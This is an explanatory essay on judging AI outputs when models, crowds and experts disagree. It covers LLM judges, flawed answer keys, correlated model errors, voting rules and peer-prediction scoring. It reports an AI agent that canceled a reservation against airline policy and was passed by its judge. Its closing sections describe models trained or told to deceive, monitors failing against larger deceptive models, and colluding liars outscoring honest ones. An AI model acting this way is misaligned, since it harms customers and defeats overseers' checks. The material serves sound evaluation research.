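A judge who sees the wrong evidence can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 episodes in which an AI agent handled a customer's request to an airline or a shop. In one, the agent politely canceled a reservation against the airline's policy, and an LLM judge read the conversation and passed it. When the judge assessed the same episodes twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's check of the database only 56.2% of the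 time.

Two human annotators independently labeled 120 of the episodes and confirmed 11 forbidden changes to the database. The judge passed at least 10 of these, even when it had the policy document. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the database changed with whether it should have, according to the benchmark's key. A stronger judge with the policy document also caught all 11, but it rejected most of the correct episodes.

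Experts' time is better used when they explain their labels in writing. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, then showed experts the cases on which the models disagreed most. The experts labeled these cases and explained their choices, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the labeling instructions. With the new instructions, the models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of a separate set of remarks, compared with 57.8% with instructions that experts had developed over six months. The models agreed more with the experts, which makes their labels more accurate only if the experts are right.

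The agreement rate between adjudicators shows how far their mistakes blur the result. Suppose two adjudicators are each right on 80% of disputes, with independent errors that favor neither side. They agree on 68% of the disputes. If the model really wins 69%, each of them will report about 61%. In general, with a the model's accuracy and c the crowd's,

measured gap = (2q − 1)(a − c)

so the 10-point gap shrinks to 6 points. The average product for the two adjudicators, calculated as in the previous section, is (2q − 1)² = 0.36, and dividing 6 points by its square root recovers the 10. The correction doesn't work if the adjudicators lean toward the same side. They will then agree more often, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

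### Disputed proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested whether cheap language models can grade proofs of olympiad problems. The benchmark has 1,000 attempted proofs, each with a correct reference solution and an expert's grade from 0 to 7, where 6 or 7 is a pass. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three model judges passed it. The results under this rule differed from the expert's on 121 proofs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then regraded 40 of the 121 without seeing the earlier grades.

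| Type of dispute | Total | Regraded | GPT-5.5 sided with the judges | GPT-5.5 sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges passed it, human failed it | 45 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Judges failed it, human passed it | 76 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The human graders won the sampled disputes 22 to 18, but the sample contains too many of the rarer type. Weighting each type by its actual frequency raises the judges' share to about 48%. The disagreement identity then puts the judges' accuracy within half a percentage point of the human graders', with a margin of error of about four points because the sample is small. Ordinary marking gives the judges an accuracy of 87.9% because it counts all 121 disputes as their mistakes.

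GPT-5.5 is also a language model, so it may share some of the judges' errors, which would bias the comparison in the judges' favor. Nobody regraded any of the 879 agreements, so the comparison can't measure either side's accuracy.

Some of the disputes were about the grading scale or the competition's conventions rather than whether a proof was correct. The judges and GPT-5.5 could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and in 32 of the 45 cases where the judges passed a proof that the human grader had failed, the human's grade was 4 or 5. A judge who agreed with a 5 had to round it down to a fail or up to a pass. GPT-5.5's reasons often depended on one convention, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The competition's rules would settle that better than a third opinion.

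Grayzel also reports agreement corrected for chance, a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About two thirds of the proofs fail, so graders who passed the same shares of proofs at random would still agree 56% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement turns the judges' 87.9% agreement with the humans into a kappa of 0.73. A judge who failed every proof would agree with the humans on 66% of proofs but have a kappa of zero.

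### Disputed answer keys

Experts also make mistakes when they write answer keys. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An AI agent checked the answers against the scientific literature, and human experts then examined a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers later organized their own review of a similar set of questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The difference suggests that a key's measured error rate depends partly on who judges the answers and how strictly.

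The exam's selection process probably made wrong answer keys more common. Its makers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a model will usually "fail" a question if the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the others. Out of 100 questions, 19 with a correct key and 5 with a wrong one survive the filter, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Any benchmark that keeps only questions where models disagree with the key will include some where the models are right.

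Having experts review an answer key costs more as the questions get harder. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day, and experts in neighboring specialties much longer. The best AI agent answered 98% of the problems correctly, for less than $3 each. Paying an expert to check an answer to a problem this hard can cost hundreds of times as much as the answer itself, and only a few people are qualified to do it.

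### When the experts may be wrong

Sometimes expert opinion is the only answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. The resulting test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model scores a point when it picks the one that a researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of 19 models, with 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test on three newer models and found that Astra scored below chance and the other two scored near chance.

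The 77% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because each label is one researcher's preference and the figure is how often other researchers' scores agreed with that label. When the researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement with researchers outside the pair was no better overall, at 49%, but it was 68% among people who were strongly confident. The final test requires both strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues chose these filters partly because they raised agreement, which may make 77% slightly too high. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

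The models' scores look very much like guessing. They average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is almost exactly the spread that 19 people tossing coins over 92 pairs would produce. The best of those coin tossers would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

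Several explanations could account for the models' failure to match the researchers:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The models are poor judges of research | Other researchers match the labels much more often | Carry out both proposals in some pairs |
| The labels are mostly noise | Researchers agreed 53% of the time at first | Have several new researchers judge each pair, with more time |
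| The researchers share a mistaken taste | All ten came from two organizations | Ask experts from elsewhere, and carry out some proposals |
| The models answer a different question | They give too much weight to how well a proposal fits its prompt | Hide the prompt and compare the reasons given |
| Neither proposal is better overall | Researchers weigh importance, novelty and feasibility differently | Ask about each quality separately |

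Noise in the labels is a weak explanation for the models' low scores on its own. If the labels and the other researchers were equally accurate and erred independently, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87%, far above the models' average. Noise also pulls scores toward 50% but not below it, so a model that reliably scored below 50% would have to be using criteria that conflict with the researchers'. But with only 92 pairs, someone who guesses will score under 40% about one time in 40, so a low score from one model may be due to chance.

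Some of the models' failures seem to be ordinary mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, even though order has no bearing on which proposal is better. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same prompt, though there were only 18 such pairs. The main version of the test asked models to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Claude Opus 5 gave its own opinion instead, its score rose from 51% to 62%, while some other models did worse.

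The researchers may not have had enough time either. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, and another 60 minutes to discuss them. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* calculated that this allowed about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that it was enough to form a considered opinion. Recordings of the discussions partly support this doubt. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work, which more time would help with. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, which experiments could settle. A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which more evidence might never resolve.

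Most likely, the models were poor at this task and the labels were too few and too noisy to show how poor. A shared mistaken taste is still possible, because the human benchmark came from the same ten people. If they all undervalued the same kind of proposal, they would agree with each other, and a model that valued it correctly would lose points.

### When an argument can be checked

Experts' opinions matter much less when one side can produce an argument that others can check. For decades, many results in computer science depended on two assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. One was about 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The other assumption was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network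 required an exponent of at least 3.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a billion numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent would reduce the number of steps by less than 2%, even ignoring the method's overhead, but the hypothesis had ruled out any lowering of the exponent.

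A poll of specialists before the proof might well have favored the hypotheses. The surprisingly popular rule could not have helped, because no respondent had evidence against the hypotheses. Adjudicators who gave only their opinions would probably have repeated the consensus. Once the proof existed, a specialist who could not have found it could still check each step without trusting the model. Someone still has to confirm that the proof answers the question people were asking, but that is a much smaller task than guessing the answer.

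Most disputed questions can't be settled by proof, such as whether one research proposal is better than another or whether a post is hateful. A partial argument can still help if it points to something checkable, such as a line in a database or a sentence that a summary got wrong.

### Letting outcomes decide

Later events answer some questions, regardless of what anyone thought at the time. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used patients' later health to judge between doctors and an algorithm. The algorithm estimated emergency patients' risk of a heart attack from their records, and the researchers looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions did not fit the estimate. Each mismatch could mean the doctor had made a mistake or had noticed something that wasn't in the records.

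The outcomes showed that doctors made mistakes in both directions. They tested many patients whose risk was low according to the algorithm, and those patients rarely benefited. They also left some high-risk patients untested, and these patients went on to have heart problems or die.

The second finding was harder to establish, because untested patients have no test results. Doctors may also have had good reasons not to test someone, such as frailty, that would make a bad outcome more likely anyway. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared patients who arrived during shifts when doctors tested more or fewer people. Since patients don't choose their shift, this comparison comes close to a random experiment, and it supported the same conclusion.

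Outcomes are more useful for judging a policy than for settling a single dispute. If the algorithm gives a patient a 10% risk of a heart attack and the patient doesn't have one, the estimate could still be right. Checking it requires outcomes from many patients with similar estimates, to see whether about one in ten of them has a heart attack.

Experiments can also provide outcomes to test research judgment against. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem, though the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37). This shows that a model can beat experts at one part of research judgment when scored on results rather than opinions.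 It doesn't show that the researchers in *TASTE* were wrong, because the models in *TasteVal* never had to decide which problems were worth solving.

The ability to choose good questions takes longer to test. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) gives an AI system only the astronomy papers published before a certain date, records the research questions it proposes, and checks whether later papers answered them. One question challenged a published estimate that a distant planet's atmosphere contained unusually little water, and three later analyses refuted the estimate.

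Someone still has to decide whether a later paper answers a question. Two people who independently classified 90 cases had little agreement beyond chance (kappa 0.17). Leading language models agreed with one another much more (0.60), but their agreement with the professional annotator was at most 0.26. If Mao had approved the models as judges because they agreed with each other, they would have looked about three times as reliable as the human comparison suggests.

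Judging a model by later publications can also reintroduce the consensus because, unlike patient outcomes, publications depend partly on what experts believe. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores models' proposals, written from the literature available in 2025, by how closely they match what researchers published in 2026. The models came close on broad directions but much less so on specific approaches. A low score could mean that a model's ideas were bad, or that they were good but nobody else pursued them.

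## What happens when the crowd is made of language models

When a model and a human crowd disagree, experts who could settle the dispute are scarce and slow, but other language models can answer the same question in seconds. How much their answers help depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, the model is right in 18 of its 26 yes/no disputes with the crowd, or 69%. Suppose a second model agrees with the first in 90% of the disputes where the first is right. If their errors are independent, the second might agree in only 10% of the disputes where the first is wrong, and its agreement then raises the first model's chance of being right to 95%. If they share many errors and the second agrees in 60% of the disputes where the first is wrong, its agreement raises that chance to only 77%. Disagreement from the second model is informative in both cases,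 lowering the chance to 20% with independent errors and 36% with shared ones.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged across all pairs. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

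Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts that two models would agree on about 52% of the questions they both got wrong if each were one standard deviation less accurate than average, and on 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Open-ended mathematics problems are a harder test because they have countless possible wrong answers. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that when several models failed a problem from the MATH benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

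A faulty answer key can also make models seem to share errors. Suppose 5% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If both models are right 60% of the time, they will give the same answer on 37% of the questions both are marked as getting wrong. If both are right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 78%, mostly because both gave the correct answer and the key was wrong. Some of the rise in agreement with accuracy may therefore come from mistakes in the key. But this effect is small for weaker models, which still agreed about half the time.

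The same problem affects a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and found that the differences for two models typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Any error in the human rating affects both differences. If the human's errors were as large as the models' and all the errors were independent, the shared human rating alone would produce a correlation of 0.5.

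Fame is one probable cause of real shared errors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that, in tests of 22 models, wrong answers leaned toward the options with the most Wikipedia page views. People make the same kind of mistake when they choose Philadelphia over Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania.

### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

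CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each draws one at random from its own stated probabilities. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with k options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer.

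Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one answer. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. An older measure, error consistency, counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would get the maximum score of 1, while CAPA would give them −0.5.

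Researchers can calculate observed agreement without an answer key, but they need one to calculate p₁ and p₂. They can therefore measure CAPA only on questions with known answers, and then have to assume that the models are about as similar on other questions.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to science and other questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but the link between similarity and score remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

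Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found higher CAPA among the more capable ones. Again, mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend. In the example with 5% of keys wrong, CAPA rises from 0.03 to 0.28 as accuracy goes from 60% to 90%, even though the models' real errors are independent.

### Five voting rules and little gain

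Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether voting makes models more truthful when nobody can check the answers. They used five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times, and in separate prompts it rated its confidence and predicted what share of language models would say yes.

The models answered four sets of questions, all with two possible answers. BoolQ tests factual knowledge, and Com2Sense tests common sense. The third set came from Humanity's Last Exam, and the fourth consisted of forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended.

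The researchers compared five ways to choose an answer: a majority vote, the most confident single response, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. They applied each rule to one model's 25 answers and to all five models' 125 answers together. No rule consistently beat a single answer. The table averages the single-model results over all the models tested.

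| Questions | Number | Single answer right | Majority of 25 right | Surprisingly popular answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Com2Sense | 100 | 64% | 46% | 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Forecasts | 100 | 51% | 50% | 50% |

One model's 25 answers help so little because they are more like one person's answers on 25 occasions than the answers of 25 people. They differ by chance, not because some rest on better evidence, so the surprisingly popular rule has no expert minority to identify.

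The models also agreed when no answer was correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. For some pairs of models, agreement corrected for chance was as high as 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, that would mean choosing the same letter for about 51% of the strings instead of 25%. The correction removes agreement that comes from both models favoring the same letter, so the models must have responded to the strings in similar ways. For instance, both might tend to pick a letter that appears in the string. This shows that models share habits as well as knowledge, but it doesn't show that those habits cause their factual errors.

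### Problems with the evidence against voting

The results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence about voting in general. The exam contains only questions that leading models had failed, so on a yes/no question a new model can be marked right only by giving the opposite answer to those models. Its score on such questions is the share on which it differs from them, so a score of 20% means it repeated their answer on the other 80%. If the key is wrong on a question, the repeated answer is correct.

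This also explains why reversing the surprisingly popular rule gave the right answer on 80% of the exam questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take that result as a sign that the rule can favor wrong answers, but on questions selected this way, reversing almost any rule based on the models' answers would work. Reversing the majority vote would score 81%. With only 35 questions, each one is also worth nearly three percentage points.

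In an appendix, the researchers write that the rule "yields large gains" on the exam and lowers accuracy on BoolQ. Their figures support neither claim, since the rule and the majority vote scored about the same on both tests.

The large drop on Com2Sense is also suspicious. For three of the four models tested, the majority of 25 answers was right about 23 percentage points less often than a single answer. That is possible only if the votes were close on a large share of questions. Close votes would often flip in a new set of 25 answers. But when the researchers changed how much randomness the models used, the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of cases. An error in processing the answers seems more likely than a real effect.

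Without these two sets, the study shows a small gain on BoolQ and none on forecasts. The researchers have also softened their conclusion. In the February 2026 preprint, they wrote that using more computing for polling "cannot" improve truthfulness in such domains. They retitled the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. In its summary for general readers, they write that polling "usually" doesn't help, but that agreement between models may still be useful as a warning that a question needs checking.

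### Truth serum for code reviews

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026), Shuo Liu had four language models judge 871 code review items. A majority vote picked the right verdict about one percentage point more often than the surprisingly popular rule or any version of the truth serum score. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

The difference is statistically significant but comes from very few items. The reported p-values are 0.031, 0.0078 and 0.0039. A standard exact test gives these values when two methods differ in correctness on six, eight and nine items, respectively, and the same method is right every time. The truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule seem to have rarely overruled the majority, and to have been wrong when they did.

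The truth serum scores did better on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, lowering calibration error by 21% to 32%. If a method treats a unanimous vote as certain but such votes are right only 90% of the time, lowering its confidence will help. Liu suggests that the scores do this by weakening the majority's signal, which slightly reduces accuracy but removes some overconfidence.

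The models were not optimizing for high scores, so the scores served only to combine their answers. Combining answers this way depends on independent evidence, which models trained on much of the same text may not have.

### Why surprising answers lose when labels are shuffled

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai and colleagues tried the surprisingly popular rule without asking models for predictions. They calculated the predictions from how often models agreed across many questions. If two models agree on 80% of yes/no questions and the first says yes, the calculation gives the second an 80% chance of saying yes. They first shuffled the answer labels on every question so that option A was no more likely to be right than option B.

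Shuffling removes the information that makes the rule work with people, such as their knowledge that Philadelphia is famous enough to attract votes. An average agreement rate contains nothing about Philadelphia, so it can't show that an answer is popular for a bad reason.

The remaining information makes the surprisingly popular rule favor the worse models. With two possible answers, the rule reduces to a vote in which each model has a weight of 1 − m. Here m is the model's average product with the others, as in the three-respondent formula, which equals its agreement rate minus its disagreement rate. Accurate models usually agree with the others more, so their votes are less surprising and count for less.

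Ai and colleagues therefore reverse this step. Their inverse rule uses the predictions that would follow if each model had given the other answer, which changes the weight to 1 + m. In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess at random. The accurate models each have an m of 1/3 and the guessers have an m of zero. On a quarter of questions, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied:

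- The surprisingly popular rule gives the accurate models a weight of 2/3 each and the guessers 1 each, so the guessers win. It is right on 75% of all questions.
- A majority vote with ties broken at random is right on 87.5%.
- The inverse rule gives the accurate models 4/3 each, so they always win.

The gains were smaller with real models. The table shows a simulation with models that are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, followed by three tests with GPT-4o and three smaller open models.

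| Questions | Majority right | Inverse rule right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two answers | 85.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Which of two responses people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a maternal health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

In the simulation, the ordinary "surprisingly popular" rule gave the right answer to 79.9% of questions. Comparing the rule with the best single model would be unfair, because nobody can identify that model without an answer key.

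The inverse rule assumes that models agree mainly because they are right. In the earlier example of a model and two crowds that share errors, it would give the model a weight of 1.40 and the crowds 1.54 and 1.46, so the best respondent would count least. Ai and colleagues also found that on MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time and the inverse rule 18.7%. A related method that first estimates each model's accuracy was right 24.8% of the time.

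### Votes among newer models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test of voting. It used 305 four-option questions and 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is less striking if it includes questions that only one model got wrong, because then there is no other wrong answer to differ from.

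A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored 74.6%. Someone with no answer key and no idea which model was best would have done better, on average, taking the vote than picking a model at random.

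At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 98.7%. The figure therefore does not support Manrique and colleagues' description of it as knowledge that the group has but can't use.

Some of the shared failures may come from the questions rather than the models. Manrique and colleagues reviewed the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed point of legal doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

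Forecasts can be scored against what happened, which avoids the problem of faulty answer keys. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for the probability of events listed on a prediction market. On 94 questions that were settled only after every model's training data ended, the models' average forecast was on the right side of 50% only 51% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 0.313. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

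A weighted combination did better, with a score of 0.241. Douven learned the weights from 160 older questions whose outcomes were known. The size of a model's weight had almost no relation to the model's accuracy but tended to be larger when its errors were less like the others'. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Shared errors can therefore be useful once researchers know the pattern, but learning it took an answer key for other questions. The human market was much more accurate. Even with market prices frozen at each model's training cutoff, the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

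Newer models don't always agree. *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact checks*, a forum post, compares verdicts from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro and two systems with web search. The five verdicts differed on about two thirds of the claims. The systems could still agree often, because if each independently gave the standard verdict 80% of the time, all five would give it on only 33% of claims. They also had four possible verdicts to choose from, and may have used the middle ones differently without disagreeing about the facts.

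None of these tests of newer models asked for vote predictions. They can't show whether better models would make the surprisingly popular rule work.

### Crowds of people and models

Models may be more useful as members of a human crowd than as a replacement for it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. According to a report in Analytik News, adding one model to a group of doctors, or one doctor to a group of models, substantially improved the results. The doctors and the models made different kinds of errors, so each could make up for the other's. However, the cases were written descriptions rather than real patients.

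Combining doctors with models helped most on open-ended questions with many possible answers, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. To see why, suppose a doctor and a model are each right 60% of the time and err independently. On a yes/no question, they will be right in 69% of the cases where they agree. If there are 20 equally likely wrong diagnoses, they will rarely make the same mistake, and a diagnosis they agree on will be right 98% of the time. That falls to 79% if the doctor is replaced by an equally accurate second model that names the same wrong diagnosis as the first in 60% of the cases where both err.

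Combining different models can also improve numerical estimates. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of the three models' estimates was more accurate than 68% of individual estimates on average, while asking the same model repeatedly gave no significant benefit.

A crowd of people and models works best if they answer separately, since doctors who read a model's diagnosis first may adopt its mistakes. Talebirad and colleagues describe a study by Schoenegger's team that compared the two approaches on a small set of forecasting questions. Models became more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

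## Scoring and training models without labels

Voting combines answers that models have already given. Developers can also train a model using agreement as the reward, which changes its future answers. A mistake that most of the models share then does more harm, because training can spread it to models that used to get the question right.

### Scoring one model's answer with another's

Qiu and colleagues apply peer prediction to language models, with a separate model making the predictions. They call this model the expert, although it can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. To score one model's answer (the source) against another's (the target), they:

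1. Have both models answer the question separately.
2. Show the expert the question and the target's answers to three earlier questions, and measure the probability it gives to the target's exact answer.
3. Show the expert the source's answers to all four questions as well, and measure that probability again.
4. Pay the source log P(target | source) − log P(target), the amount by which its answers improved the prediction.

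They repeat this for every pair of models and add up each source's scores.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Pennsylvania. At first the expert gives a 70% chance that the target will say Philadelphia and a 30% chance that it will say Harrisburg. If the source says Philadelphia, the 70% rises to 85%. If the source says Harrisburg, it falls to 35%. The source then earns:

| Source's answer | Target says Philadelphia | Target says Harrisburg |
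|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | log(0.85/0.70) = +0.19 | log(0.15/0.30) = −0.69 |
| Harrisburg | log(0.35/0.70) = −0.69 | log(0.65/0.30) = +0.77 |

Real answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long and mostly reasoning. In the table, the answers "Harrisburg" and "Philadelphia" help to predict each other by exactly the same amount. This symmetry holds for any expert whose probabilities obey Bayes' rule, so with such an expert, comparing two models with each other gives the better-informed one no advantage. That conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' expectation that well-informed answers will score best. They reason that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess others' mistakes, while someone who gets it wrong can't predict the correct solution.

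### Repairing a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on 85 subjects and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. They first made Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used in scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from an LLM judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

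The scores could also help identify deceptive models. LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so its prediction depends more on the source's answer and loses more accuracy when that answer is misleading.

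A weaker expert wasn't always better. In one test, six experts each compared an honest and a deceptive copy of each of six models. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the model. Averaged over the six models, Qwen2.5-7B was the best expert at 74%, the smallest expert reached 70%, and Qwen2.5-3B was the worst at 58%.

This test had only two participants at a time, so an expert that followed Bayes' rule would have given both the same score for predicting each other. The difference must come from the experts' departures from Bayes' rule, or from comparing each answer with itself, which the main version of the algorithm also does. Neither is the reason honesty should win according to the theory.

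Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is also easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with the best expert, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A 7-billion-parameter LLM judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute these low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome. This explains only part of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of 0.80.

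When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the two were strongly correlated in mathematics (0.80), biology (0.82) and physics (0.75). The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, which includes questions like the one about Pennsylvania's capital, it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy.

### What the theorems cover

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium under their scoring rule, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. The proof assumes that each model has one private answer, which it can report or change by a fixed rule, and that all the models and experts have a common prior. The average score is then the mutual information between two models' answers, which lying can't increase.

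The equilibrium result covers a single model that lies while the others are honest. A group that lies together is harder to rule out, because the proof assumes that the experts adjust to whatever the models do. If every model always answered Philadelphia, an expert that had adjusted would predict Philadelphia with certainty, and every model would score zero. If the expert still predicted that 30% would answer Harrisburg, each model would score +0.19 per comparison.

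In the experiments, the expert sees three earlier answers from each model, which gives it little chance to adjust. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single liar scored worse than the honest models, but two or three liars scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored better when there were two liars, and results were mixed when there were three.

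A second theorem drops the common prior. It allows beliefs to differ, provided that those of the models and the experts come from the same population and there are enough of both. The number of models, and the number of experts, must each be at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + (number of possible answers)/δ]

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, ε is the most a liar could gain, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four options, if I₀ + L₀ is 2, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 models and 1,500 experts. If the answer can be any text of under 1,024 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each.

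Most of the experiments used a handful of models and one expert. Smaller groups may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, though only experiments can show whether they do.

### Instructed lies and sincere mistakes

Most of the deceptive models in these experiments were instructed to write false but extremely convincing answers. A question usually has many possible wrong answers, so a lie that one model invents is unlikely to help predict what the others say. A shared misconception does help, because the models that hold it give the same wrong answer.

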